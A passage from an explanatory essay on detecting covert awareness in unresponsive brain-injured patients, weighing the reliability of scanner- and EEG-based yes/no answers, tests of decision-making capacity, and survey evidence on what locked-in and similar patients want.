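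No one could independently confirm this. The reason to believe it is that the same kind of signal had given correct answers to questions that people could check. But that supports this answer only if he was as alert for this question as for the others and found it as easy. "Are you in a hospital?" has an obvious answer, but to say whether he is in pain, a patient has to attend to his own body, decide whether an ache counts, and work out whether the question is about this minute or his life in general. Even a truthful "no" from someone lying still in a scanner doesn't rule out pain at other times, such as when a nurse turns him at night.

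If his answers were right 80 per cent of the time, and there was a 50 per cent chance before the scan that he was in pain, then after one "no" there would still be a one in five chance that he was. That is too high to justify taking anyone off painkillers, though a "yes" under the same conditions would be a very good reason to start them.

### Following a command but failing to answer

Some people who pass a command test cannot use the same method to communicate. In *Dissociations between behavioural and functional magnetic resonance imaging-based evaluations of cognitive function*, Bardin, Fins and colleagues (2011) gave seven people with severe brain injuries increasingly difficult imagery tasks. They first asked them to imagine an action on command, and in later stages to use the same imagery to answer questions. All 14 healthy volunteers passed every stage.

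The patients' results were much less consistent. Some followed commands in the scanner but could not convey correct answers there. Some who could communicate by gesture or speech at the bedside failed to do so by imagery. An unresponsive patient's failure to answer in the scanner is therefore weak evidence that she has nothing to say.

Answering a question is harder than following a command, which only requires a patient to do what the voice has just told her. To answer, she has to understand the question, find the answer, recall which scene stands for it and choose that scene over the other one, with no further help from the voice. A patient with a poor memory could know the answer but fail to recall which scene stands for it.

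*The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* studied how 13 healthy people selected actions, which they either performed or imagined. The brain activity involved in selecting an action did not depend on whether the person carried it out. From this, the researchers argue that a patient who communicates by choosing between two mental responses shows the same level of cognitive function as one who communicates by moving. That seems reasonable, but it rests on finding no difference in a small group, and healthy people find both versions easy. Patients in Bardin's study could respond in one way but not the other, which suggests that the two abilities do not always go together after an injury.

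### Learning to control a tone

Patient 23 could not find out whether the scanner had picked up his answer. A brain-computer interface, which turns measured brain activity into an output, can give a patient immediate feedback, and so a chance to improve.

Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University built a simple brain-computer interface for intensive care. As Arab48 describes it, the patient hears beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asks her to speed them up by repeatedly trying to open and close her right hand. To slow them down, she has to stop trying. A bedside computer analyses her EEG as it arrives and adjusts the beeps to match. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), the voice encourages her when the beeps change and congratulates her when she reaches the target.

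About one in three of the 41 unresponsive patients managed this within days of their injury, after brief training. The method is attractive partly because intensive care units use EEG every day. Claassen says the only sophisticated part is the computer program.

Controlling a tone differs from answering a question because the voice tells the patient which way to move the tone, so she never has to decide anything. The computer can also check her response against the instruction. Nobody has reported asking these patients a yes-or-no question. The obvious next step would be to let fast beeps mean yes and slow beeps mean no, but the patient would then need all the extra abilities that some of Bardin's patients lacked. The computer also could not congratulate her, because the right answer would be unknown.

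Claassen calls the system "only a first step" and hopes that patients will eventually be able to tell their doctors whether they are hungry or in pain. Participants and their families suggested adding a relative's voice and ways to detect pain and hunger.

### Training for months, then asking

Another team did ask questions, after long training. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, du Bois, Korik and colleagues worked in hospitals, care homes and private houses with 14 vegetative patients, 17 minimally conscious patients and 11 people with locked-in syndrome. Each patient learned to imagine two movements, such as lifting a weight with the right arm or with the left. The team chose the movements with relatives or clinicians, to avoid relying on injured parts of the brain.

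The first two sessions tested whether software could tell a patient's two movements apart. In the next four, patients practised with feedback from music or noise, which moved towards one ear or the other depending on which movement the software detected. Patients who passed this stage then answered questions, usually in sessions seven to ten, though some continued to a thirteenth.

Each run lasted 8 to 11 minutes and contained 48 questions recorded by a relative or carer. Most questions came in pairs, so that yes and no were correct equally often. For example, one version of "Is your name ...?" used the patient's real name and the other used a wrong one. The patient had five seconds to answer each question by imagining the movement that meant yes or the one that meant no. Six of the vegetative patients, 12 of the minimally conscious patients and 10 of the locked-in patients reached this stage.

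The software identified the right answer 76 to 78 per cent of the time in the vegetative and minimally conscious groups, and more than 80 per cent in the locked-in group. Despite these rates, the researchers call yes-or-no communication from single answers "theoretical", and suggest that averaging many repetitions might allow a slow form of it. They also warn that the question-by-question analysis covers only a small sample.

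The software would probably be less accurate in a live conversation. The researchers trained it to recognize "yes" and "no" on questions whose answers they already knew, then tested it on other questions from the same ten minutes. A doctor asking whether a patient is in pain doesn't know the answer, so she would need software trained on that patient's signals on an earlier occasion. The researchers say that accuracy may not hold from one run to the next, because patients tire and their awareness shifts.

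The reported accuracy is also a best case. For each run, the software tried many combinations of electrodes, frequencies and time windows, and kept the one that reached the highest peak. When the team measured accuracy in the second before the response period, it was between 54 and 65.5 per cent, although guessing should give 50. Comparing the answers with this baseline still makes them look too accurate, because the software could search 6.6 seconds of response time for its highest peak but only one second of the baseline. In the tests on silent recordings described earlier, a rebuilt version of this team's selection rule found command following in 22 per cent of people who had received no command.

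Questions raise a further difficulty of their own. If "yes" trials contain the patient's real name and "no" trials a stranger's, the brain may react differently to the two even if the patient isn't answering, and software trained to separate them might be detecting recognition rather than an answer. Vegetative patients did better with questions than in training, which the researchers attribute to the familiar voices, since these may have held the patients' attention. They may well be right, but an automatic reaction to familiar facts would look much the same. To limit such effects, the team left out the first 0.4 seconds after each question, and it argues that the sounds were too brief to explain the result. It plans to vary which movement means "yes" in future studies, which would help. A stronger test would be to train the software only on left-arm and right-arm commands, then ask the questions.

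Monti's team did roughly that in 2010. The localizer scans fixed the meaning of each signal before anyone asked Patient 23 about his father.

### A man who spelled sentences

The most detailed messages from someone unable to move at all come from a man with ALS, not a brain injury. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes how he lost the last eye movements he could use to communicate. Surgeons implanted two small grids of 64 electrodes each in parts of his brain that control movement.

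For almost three months, the team asked him to attempt or imagine movements, without useful results. They then played him a tone that rose and fell with the activity of the nerve cells near the electrodes. He soon learned to hold it high for yes and low for no. A computer read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one. This took about a minute per letter, and he produced intelligible text on fewer than half of the days he tried. He asked for particular food and music, and spelled out a message to his small son.

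A long, readable message is good evidence that the signal is real, because a random series of yeses and noes would spell gibberish. A single "yes" can't be checked this way, because a random signal could also produce it.

However, the group's earlier work is a reason for caution. In 2017, Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and others reported in *PLOS Biology* that four people with ALS had answered yes-or-no questions through near-infrared light measurements, with about 70 per cent accuracy. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and could not confirm this. In 2019, Germany's main research funding body found that Chaudhary and Birbaumer had committed scientific misconduct, partly because the data were incomplete, and the journal retracted the paper. Birbaumer stood by the findings. The 2022 study used a different method and included other researchers, so the retraction does not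 refute it. But the study describes only one man, and it would be more convincing if an unconnected group achieved the same result.

Even taken at face value, this case provides little evidence about patients with a disorder of consciousness. ALS can paralyse a person while leaving much of the mind intact, and this man had communicated with his eyes until shortly before. He knew what his family wanted to hear from him and how a spelling system works. A patient who has been silent since a cardiac arrest may have lost some of the abilities this man relied on.

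### Who wrote the message?

In November 2009, newspapers around the world reported on Rom Houben, a Belgian whom doctors had considered vegetative for 23 years after a car crash. Steven Laureys's team in Liège had re-examined him and found that he was conscious. He now appeared to be typing fluent messages on a touchscreen while a speech therapist supported his hand. One message described screaming without anyone hearing.

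Critics recognised the technique as facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of a person who cannot type alone. In controlled tests since the 1990s, the words had repeatedly come from the helper, who usually did not know she was writing them. Small unconscious movements are enough to guide another person's finger.

Laureys then ran a proper test. While the therapist was out of the room, he showed Houben objects or told him words, 15 in all. When she came back, Houben was to type what he had seen or heard. *Der Spiegel* reported in February 2010 that he did not get a single one right, which showed that the typed messages had been the therapist's.

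Laureys's team had based the new diagnosis on examinations and scans that did not depend on the therapist, so there was still reason to think Houben was conscious. He may also have had messages to send. For months, though, people had taken somebody else's sentences for his, including sentences about his suffering. If one of those sentences had been a request about his treatment, his family might well have acted on it.

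The test Laureys used can be applied to any method of communication. It checks whether the patient can convey information that nobody else involved in producing or interpreting the answers has. Patient 23's answers met this standard, since the people reading his scans did not know his father's name. Naci and Owen's results meet it only where the people analysing the scans did not know the right answer.

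Software can shape the answers as a helper can, even when no one touches the patient. An analyst who knows the right answer may pick the time window in which the signal agrees with it. A program may try hundreds of settings and keep whichever gives the most correct replies. When a decoder uses a language model to complete sentences, the words may come from the model instead of the patient. The remedy in each case is to fix every analysis setting before the patient answers, then ask a question that neither the analyst nor the program could answer correctly without the patient.

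### Asking the same question again

With a slow and unreliable signal, the natural thing to do is repeat the question and go with the majority. If each answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

So five askings raise the accuracy from 80 to about 94 per cent. The gain depends heavily on where one starts:

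| Accuracy of one answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% |

At 60 per cent accuracy, a question would have to be asked about 60 times to reach 94 per cent, which is more than most patients could stay awake for. At 80 per cent, asking it five times would take about a minute at the pace of du Bois and colleagues' EEG sessions, but nearly half an hour in a scanner, where one question can take five minutes.

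The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one asking does not make a mistake on the next more likely. This is often false for brain-injured patients. Suppose a patient has good days, when 95 per cent of her answers are right, and bad days, when she is too drowsy to do better than chance. If two days in three are good, her average is 80 per cent. The majority of five answers is almost always right on a good day, but right only half the time on a bad day. Five askings on one randomly chosen day therefore give the right answer 83 per cent of the time, which is barely better than asking once.

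The software can also be biased toward one answer. If muscle tension in a patient's jaw resembles the signal for yes, she will seem to say yes however often she is asked. Some brain injuries make people repeat their last response whatever the next question is. A patient who has misunderstood the question will give the same wrong answer every time, and the repetition will make that answer look more certain.

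Changing the question can catch some of these errors. A patient who understands both "Are you in pain?" and "Are you free of pain?" should give opposite answers, but a decoder stuck on yes will give yes for both. The wording has to be simple, because a patient who has trouble with negatives or unfamiliar phrases may also fail this test. Having tennis mean no for half of the session controls for a bias towards one of the imagined scenes.

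Asking questions with known answers first can screen out most of the bad days. If the patient above were asked five of them, and the session continued only if she got all five right, she would pass on about 77 per cent of good days and 3 per cent of bad ones. In the sessions she passed, the majority answer from five further responses would be right about 99 per cent of the time, provided she stayed as alert as she was for the check. However, almost half of her sessions would end before she was asked the question that mattered.

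Asking the question once a day for five days also makes the errors more independent and brings accuracy back close to 94 per cent. This works for questions about her brother's name or whether she wants to see a certain friend. It works badly for questions about pain, because her pain may change from day to day, so her five answers could differ even if all were correct.

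## Whether a covertly aware patient can make a decision

A patient may answer simple questions reliably and still be unable to decide about her own treatment. A four-year-old can report truthfully that his arm hurts, but adults decide whether he has an operation on it. Making a medical choice requires decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express that particular choice.

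Doctors can mistake alertness for capacity even in patients who talk. Relias Media's *Decision-Making Capacity in the ICU* describes a study by Bertrand and colleagues, who compared clinicians' opinions of intensive care patients' capacity with the patients' scores on a short test of memory and thinking. The clinicians widely overestimated capacity, most often in the more alert patients. A low score on such a test does not prove that someone is unfit to make a given decision, so the study may exaggerate the error. But Relias Media quotes a philosopher who spent weeks in intensive care, where she sat up in bed reading and answered questions appropriately. She says she was "a psychological mess" and should not have taken part in decisions.

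### Four abilities, judged for one decision

Suppose a doctor offers a woman an operation on her broken hip. She understands the offer if she can explain what the surgeon would do and what might go wrong. She appreciates it if she accepts that the broken hip is hers and that she will be confined to bed if she refuses. She reasons about it if she can compare the operation with the alternative in light of what she cares about, such as getting back to her garden. She expresses a choice if she gives an answer and keeps to it long enough for someone to act on it.

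Appreciation is easy to confuse with understanding. Some people with brain injuries do not know that they are injured, a condition called anosognosia. A man whose left side was paralysed by a stroke may explain accurately what a stroke does but deny that he has had one.

Doctors judge capacity for one decision at a time. A patient may be able to choose who visits her but not whether to join a drug trial, and her capacity may change over the course of a day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. Doctors presume that patients with disorders of consciousness cannot. Istace argues in *Empowering the voiceless* that this presumption is no longer self-evident, because imaging has revealed awareness in some of these patients and allowed a few to communicate. Peterson's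 2016 philosophy thesis, *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity After Severe Brain Injury*, argues for testing capacity after such an injury rather than presuming it.

The usual test is an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The doctor explains the illness and the treatment, asks the patient to repeat the main points in her own words, and then asks what she thinks about them and why. The doctor scores each answer, but there is no passing score, because the level required depends on the decision. Nearly every item requires the patient to talk.

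### What a followed command leaves open

A patient needs hearing, language, memory and sustained attention to follow a command to imagine playing tennis. Someone with none of these abilities very probably couldn't make a medical decision, so a positive test removes some basic doubts about whether the patient can make one.

Responding to a task's cue words does not show whether a patient knows where she is, why she cannot move or how many years have passed. It also does not show whether she can learn something new or compare two possible futures. Naci, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Covert narrative capacity*, point out that the experimenters made the task artificial on purpose. The bare cue words make the evidence of awareness stronger but give the patient no chance to show other abilities.

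Correct answers to questions reveal more about a patient's mental abilities. Peterson describes a Mr R., very probably the Canadian whom the BBC reported on in 2012. Clinical staff examined him 20 times at the bedside in 2012 and 2013 and found no sign of awareness. In the scanner, he correctly identified the date and the name of his support worker, whom he had met after his accident. He had therefore formed at least one lasting memory since the injury and was keeping track of time. This kind of memory matters for capacity, because a patient who forgets a doctor's explanation within minutes cannot weigh it.

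### A Hitchcock film in the scanner

Naci, Cusack and colleagues (2014), in *A common neural code for similar conscious experiences in different individuals*, looked for signs of a richer mental life by asking patients only to watch an eight-minute Alfred Hitchcock film. In it, a young boy finds his uncle's revolver, loads it and points it at people at home and in town, unaware of the danger.

One group of healthy volunteers watched the film in a scanner. Activity in brain areas that handle sight and sound rose and fell at the same times in different volunteers, as expected when people see and hear the same things. The same happened in frontal and parietal regions that support executive function, the ability to plan, keep track of events and combine new information with what one already knows.

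To find out what drove the frontal and parietal activity, the researchers used two more groups outside the scanner. One provided a measure of how much mental effort the film demanded at each moment, and the other rated its suspense every two seconds. Both measures predicted this activity in the people in the scanner.

The researchers then used the healthy viewers' brain activity to predict what an unresponsive patient's brain would do if he was following the film. The prediction matched one man who had been unresponsive for 16 years. His frontal and parietal activity was synchronised with that of the healthy viewers, and it also rose and fell with the measures of effort and suspense.

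Much of the suspense depends on remembering from an earlier scene that the gun is loaded, so it is not obvious why activity would track the suspense in a brain that registered only sounds and shapes. The comparison also relies on the timing of activity rather than its exact location, which suits an injured brain. However, tense moments often come with close-ups and sudden sounds, so simpler reactions may account for some of the match. Nachev and Husain's objection to the tennis scan also applies, since activity that accompanies following a plot in healthy people might have another cause in this man. The match is good evidence that he followed the story, but no one could confirm this by asking him what happened in it.

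### From following a story to having one

The title of *Covert narrative capacity* refers to the ability to understand complex, realistic stories that develop over time. In the paper, Naci and colleagues describe what else must be true of a patient with this ability, and they are more confident about some of their conclusions than others.

They think the film shows fairly directly that the man could see, hear, recognise the characters and use executive function. They are less sure about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A viewer needs it to understand that the boy thinks his gun is a toy, but the experiment did not test it separately. They suggest adapting standard tests so that patients can answer yes or no. For example, a researcher could ask whether the boy knows that the gun is dangerous.

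The evidence for moral judgement is weaker. Healthy viewers' frontal and parietal regions responded more strongly when the boy aimed at a person than at a wall, and most strongly when he aimed at his mother. The patient's activity was similar. Naci and colleagues suggest that the viewers were registering who matters morally. But a threat to his mother is also more frightening than a threat to a wall, so the activity could reflect fear, a moral response or both.

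The most ambitious inference is from a patient's response to the film to how he sees his own life. To feel suspense, a person must anticipate what may happen next. Someone who can do this for a fictional boy, the argument goes, may also be able to see his own life as connected events, with a past and a future. He could then have hopes and plans as well as passing sensations, and could care how a treatment turns out. Naci and colleagues say that the evidence from the film strongly suggests this but does not prove it, and they would check by asking the patient about himself.

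They are right not to claim more. Following the film is good evidence that a patient has much of what understanding requires, and some evidence that he can reason. It is very little evidence of appreciation, which depends on what he believes about himself. A man who denies that he is paralysed, for example, may follow a television drama perfectly well.

A failure on the film test is also hard to interpret, because the patient may be blind, exhausted or unable to understand speech. The researchers have developed a similar test that uses only sound for patients who cannot see.

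### A capacity test made of yes and no

Peterson, Naci and colleagues (2013) proposed a way to test capacity in people who can answer only through a scanner. *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity in the Behaviorally Nonresponsive Patient With Residual Covert Awareness* breaks each of the four abilities assessed in the MacArthur interview into simpler mental functions. As Weijer and colleagues summarise the proposal in *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* (2014), researchers would adapt established psychological tests of those functions so that patients could answer yes or no. A patient who did well would have shown the components of capacity without speaking.

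Peterson's thesis adds two steps, because a person with good memory and attention may still be unable to make a specific decision. After testing these functions, the assessor gives the patient a vignette, a very short account of one real choice, and asks questions about it. A supporter then helps the patient with the decision. Peterson wrote sample vignettes about physiotherapy and about joining research on amantadine, a drug that can speed recovery after brain injury.

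Suppose a therapist could stretch a patient's arms in the morning or the evening, and the morning sessions are shorter but hurt more. The table lists Peterson's mental functions alongside questions that could test each ability for this choice.

| Ability | Functions it draws on | A possible question | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Working memory, knowledge of meanings | "Do morning sessions hurt more?" | Mistakes that nobody thought to ask about |
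| Appreciation | Executive function | "Will the therapist stretch your arms?" | Whether she believes it or is repeating what she heard |
| Reasoning | Memory of her own life, abstract thinking | "Would evenings suit someone who hates pain?" | Her own reasons |
| Expressing a choice | Language | "Do you want mornings?" | An option that nobody offered, such as no stretching at all |

Understanding is the easiest ability to test with yes-or-no questions, because the assessor knows the right answers. A consistent choice is also fairly easy to check by asking again another day. Appreciation and reasoning are much harder to test, because they depend on what the patient believes about herself and why she prefers one option to another, and she can only say yes or no to reasons that somebody else has thought of.

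A capable patient can also fail the test because the scanner misreads her answers. Suppose an assessor asks ten questions about the vignette and requires eight correct answers. Someone who is guessing will pass about 5 per cent of the time, which is acceptable for a choice about stretching. But if the scanner reads each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, a patient who understands everything will fail 32 per cent of the time. Asking each question several times would help, but ten questions already take about 50 minutes in a scanner.

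Peterson accepts that his method produces weaker evidence than an ordinary interview, so he concludes that patients who pass should take part only in some decisions with low to medium stakes. Weijer and colleagues also want the threshold to depend on the stakes.

### Too permissive, or too demanding

*AJOB Neuroscience* published the 2013 proposal with commentaries in the same issue. In one of them, *Interface Cannot Replace Interlocution*, Ralf Jox calls the proposal's concept of capacity reductionist. A yes-or-no test does not let a doctor ask "why?", notice a hesitation or discover an unexpected misunderstanding, as she could in a conversation. Separate tests of memory and attention may also fail to identify a patient who has these abilities but cannot combine them to make a decision.

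Peterson's vignettes partly meet Jox's objection, since they require the patient to use her abilities together on a real choice. Peterson treats the tests of separate functions only as a guide to who may have capacity. Conversation is also less of a safeguard than it seems. The philosopher in intensive care could talk, but no one asked the question that would have let her explain her confusion. A patient limited to yes and no could hardly have explained it even if asked. Jox's objection is strongest for decisions that depend on the patient's reasons.

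Another commentary called for objective assessments of quality of life in treatment decisions, which would keep those decisions from resting only on a few uncertain answers.

A capacity test can also be too strict. L. Syd M. Johnson's commentary discusses stable values and the "disability paradox", the finding that many people with serious disabilities rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. A patient who had adapted to her condition could fail if an assessor mistook her changed values for confusion. A fair test would require her current answers to agree with each other over several sessions, whatever she believed before the injury. In a press release by Walikainen, Johnson suggests that brain imaging might one day measure the well-being of people who cannot report it. Doctors could use this to learn how a patient feels, but they would still need another way to learn what she chooses.

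Others object to testing the patient alone, because few people make a medical decision without asking a relative or having the doctor explain it again. Istace's paper and Peterson's thesis both favour supported decision-making, in which someone helps the patient decide. Peterson calls this helper a medical trustee, who may explain the choice, interpret the patient's answers or, if necessary, make the decision.

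Someone who explains the choice before the patient answers can do much good, and others can check what she said. Interpreting the answers is riskier. Rom Houben's therapist believed she was helping him express himself, but the words were hers. A trustee who reads hesitant yeses and noes as "what he really means" could make the same mistake in good faith. Peterson recognises that a trustee may be mistaken, and that it may be unclear whom the trustee is supporting.

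In *Musings on Consciousness, Technology and Bioethics* (2013), Adrian Owen argues that if someone must judge whether brain-injured people live or die, it is better to involve them than to leave the judgment entirely to doctors and relatives. That is a good reason to seek a patient's views, but her answer need not be final. Her doctors could take it as one piece of evidence about what she wants, which would require much less certainty than treating it as an order.

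### Two questions to one patient

A hypothetical patient is on a ventilator, and 80 per cent of her answers in brain tests have been right. Her doctors are considering asking her "Are you in pain?" and "Do you want treatment to stop?"

To answer the question about pain, she has to attend to her own body, but she doesn't need to know her prognosis or compare options. She is reporting a symptom, as the child with the sore arm does, rather than making a decision.

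Missing a patient's pain is much worse than treating pain she does not have. If she is in pain and her doctors read her answer as "no", she may go on suffering without being able to tell anyone. If she is comfortable and they read it as "yes", she will get painkillers she does not need, which may make her drowsy and harder to test. If her doctors judged the untreated pain to be four times as bad as the unneeded painkillers, it would make sense to treat her whenever the chance of pain is above one in five.

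If the chance of pain was even beforehand, a "yes" would raise it well above that line and a single "no" would lower it exactly to the line, by the same arithmetic as for Scott Routley's answer. A second "no" would lower it to about 6 per cent, if the two errors are unrelated. The staff should therefore ask about pain two or three times in a session, with the usual checks of asking questions with known answers first and a reversed question, such as "Are you comfortable?", afterwards. They should repeat the session on other days and after she has been moved, and keep treating any injury that would normally hurt, whatever she answers.

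Answering the question about stopping treatment requires far more of her. She has to know which treatment they mean, that she cannot breathe without the ventilator and that she will die if they turn it off. She also has to believe that all this applies to her. To choose well, she needs some idea of her chances of recovery, what her life could be like in a year and whether better pain relief would change her mind.

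Doctors should be very sure of a patient's "yes" to stopping treatment, because a mistaken one could kill her. A mistaken "no" would keep her on a machine she does not want, perhaps for years, but they could ask her again next month. Suppose they put the chance that she wants to stop at one in ten before asking, and want to be 99 per cent sure before they act. With an error rate of 20 per cent, a "yes" is four times as likely from someone who wants to stop as from someone who doesn't, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by four. Five in a row would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 1,024 to 9, or slightly over 99 per cent.

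Five answers seem very little evidence for such a decision. The calculation covers only errors in reading her signal, and the more serious risk is that she has misunderstood the question. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in her position, ten understand the question and want to stop treatment. Another five think "treatment" means the noisy scan they are lying in, and want that to stop. Even perfect equipment would record a yes from all 15 every time, although five of them did not ask to end their treatment.

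Doctors can find those five only by asking different questions. "Does a machine breathe for you?" and "Would you die without it?" test whether she understands what stopping means. "Do you want the machine to stay on?" should get the opposite answer to a question about turning it off. After her doctors have treated her pain and any depression, they can ask again to see whether the wish persists. Asking ten such questions five times each would take more than four hours in a scanner, or about ten minutes at the pace of du Bois and colleagues' EEG sessions. She would also have to give the same answers over several weeks, because a wish to die can pass.

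Even if she answered every question correctly, her doctors would know only that she understood the facts they had thought to mention. They would not know how she weighed those facts, or whether she was afraid of something they could easily fix. A patient who can speak might explain that she is refusing treatment because she thinks her family has run out of money. The woman on the ventilator could tell them this only if someone guessed it and asked her.

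### Why some would start with small decisions

Peterson argues for limiting covertly aware patients to low- and medium-stakes decisions because the test is weak. A patient may have the capacity for a serious decision even if she fails to show it, and a faster or more accurate way of communicating would justify a higher limit. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* describes a threshold that depends on the stakes. One objection is that if more serious choices required more ability, a patient might be able to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it, even though both answers require her to understand the same facts. This is less of a problem if higher stakes mean that doctors need more evidence of the same abilities, though in practice refusals would still meet more resistance.

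*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* reports that only a handful of research institutions worldwide use functional imaging to detect covert awareness. Hours of scanning would be hard to justify just to let a patient choose when to have physiotherapy. Offering the same choice through EEG at the bedside could be worthwhile. A paralysed person decides almost nothing about her day, so choosing the music, a visitor or the time of an uncomfortable procedure may mean a lot to her.

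Small choices would also give her doctors a record for judging how reliable her answers are. If she asks for the radio in the morning, confirms on later days that she still wants it, and says no to a station her family knows she dislikes, they have some reason to trust her answers about preferences. A mistake would mean only an hour of music she didn't want. The record would still not show that she could weigh a life-or-death decision.

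The people asking also have to be ready to act. If a patient says that she is in pain and nobody changes her drugs, she is arguably worse off than before, since she now knows that someone heard her. The harm could be much greater if the question is about ending treatment, because relatives and courts may have the legal power to decide, and her answer may not bind them. Before asking, they should tell her plainly what her answer can change.

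## What covertly aware patients might want

No published study appears to have recorded a covertly aware patient's considered wishes about her own life. The closest is the case of the man who, after 12 years without responding, answered a question about pain while in the scanner. Graham (2021) reports in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* that he also answered repeatedly that he still enjoyed watching hockey on television. That answer doesn't show whether he wanted to go on living, and nobody has reported asking him.

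The evidence about what covertly aware patients want is indirect. Most of it comes from people with locked-in syndrome, who are paralysed but can communicate. A little comes from people who recovered and remember being unresponsive, and the rest comes from healthy people imagining themselves in such a condition.

### Happiness among locked-in people

*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of a questionnaire that a team in Liège and the French association for locked-in syndrome sent to 168 of the association's members in January 2008. Of the 91 people who replied, 65 answered enough questions to be included. They had been locked in for between one and 28 years, with a median of eight.

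Each person rated their present well-being from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before the injury. The researchers chose this scale because people who are simply asked how happy they are may compare themselves with other patients. Forty-seven people (72 per cent) gave a score of zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 were mostly very unhappy, with a median of −4.

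The happy majority led limited lives by ordinary standards. Only 21 per cent of the whole group spent most of the day on activities they thought important, though 82 per cent were comfortable with their personal relationships.

Of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia, four (7 per cent) wished for it. Even if the sample was typical, it was so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 per cent. But 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only half of the happy respondents wanted resuscitation, so being content with life did not always mean wanting doctors to prolong it.

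The survey probably makes locked-in life look better than it is. Bruno and colleagues suspect that some people did not reply because they were doing badly, and those who skipped the well-being questions were in more pain than those who answered. The happy share would fall from 72 to 28 per cent if all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, and rise to 89 per cent if they were all happy. Respondents also needed a helper to pass on their answers, and some may not have wanted to tell a wife or son that they were miserable.

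People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy people may have died sooner and so dropped out of the comparison. A follow-up by Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, partly addresses this problem because it compares answers from the same 39 people in 2007 and 2013, though it could not include anyone who had died in between. As Graham summarises it, nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life. The one person who had wanted euthanasia in 2007 no longer did. However, of the 23 who had wanted resuscitation, only 15 still wanted it in 2013.

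### People who would choose the ventilator again

Motor neurone disease (ALS) can leave a person just as paralysed. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues spent three to four hours interviewing each of 19 such patients at home in Poland for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019). Most answered by looking at letters on a screen while a camera tracked their eyes, and others answered by blinking.

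All 19 would choose the same life support again. Seventeen had a ventilator connected through the windpipe and a feeding tube through the abdomen. Only two had a clinically significant wish to hasten death, although about a quarter had clinically relevant depression and eight rated their quality of life below zero on the scale used in France.

Doctors had put 12 of these patients on a ventilator in an emergency, without advance planning, and seven of them had received no information about it beforehand. These patients fared no worse on any measure than those who had planned it. This matters because people who firmly refuse a ventilator die without one, so surveys of ventilated patients usually leave them out. The seven had not chosen ventilation in advance, so they were not selected in this way.

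However, the interviewers had contacted 103 caregivers and heard back from only 25. Every patient they interviewed lived with a caregiver, and under Polish law the patients could not have the ventilator switched off. Some may have come to accept a situation they could not change.

People who are content may still be in pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people reported pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. Most of those in pain had not told the clinical staff, although they had some means of communicating. A covertly aware patient is even less likely to be treated for pain, because she cannot raise the subject.

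### Memories of being taken for unconscious

Michael Young, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, has been interviewing people who recovered from covert awareness. He told McDonough about one man who vividly remembered conversations and experiences from a time when others did not realise he was aware. Young calls them "memories that remain traumatic to him to this day" and says the man might have been spared them if someone had detected his awareness. At least one other patient with a vegetative diagnosis has reported rich memories of the time when he did not respond.

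In the few accounts available, people remember wanting someone to notice them. In Longreads' *Life with locked in syndrome* (2026), a man called Bram recalls knowing that staff had moved him to the part of the hospital for the sickest patients. He heard his father pleading with the doctors, saying that any sign of life meant hope, and realised that he had to make contact. He could only open his eyes, and eventually a doctor noticed.

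These accounts show that being mistaken for unconscious can be terrible. They are a weak guide to how it feels for most patients, because they come only from people who recovered well enough to speak and whose memory was working at the time. Memories of intensive care may also include hallucinations. Graham notes that people paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome can develop psychotic symptoms, anxiety or depression after a long stay in intensive care.

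A patient can also recover well after a frightening month. Scientific American describes a patient named Mazurkevich, whose brain responded to requests about a week before her body did. Within a year, she had recovered without major limitations, and later worked as a pharmacy technician. If someone had asked her during that first week whether she wanted to live, her answer might have depended on whether she knew she could recover so well.

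### What healthy people say they would want

In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, Demertzi, Jox and colleagues (2014) asked audiences at 59 scientific and medical meetings between 2007 and 2009 about locked-in syndrome. They analysed answers from 3,332 people in 33 countries. About half were physicians or other clinicians, and most of the rest were university students or school pupils. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making* gives figures for two other conditions from a similar survey of European health professionals.

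| Imagined condition, lasting over a year | Treatment can be stopped | Would not want to be kept alive oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 66% | 82% |
| Minimally conscious state | 28% | 67% |
| Locked-in syndrome | 24% | 56% |

For every condition, more people would refuse treatment for themselves than would accept stopping it in patients generally. These views are consistent, since a person can dread a condition without thinking that doctors should let other people die of it. The question about patients also did not specify whether the patient had asked for treatment to stop, which would matter a great deal to most people.

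Many respondents also ranked the conditions as if awareness were a burden. In the survey on locked-in syndrome, 59 per cent thought the syndrome worse for the patient than being vegetative or minimally conscious. In the other survey, 54 per cent of the health professionals thought the minimally conscious state worse for the patient than the vegetative state, but they were much less willing to stop treatment for a minimally conscious patient.

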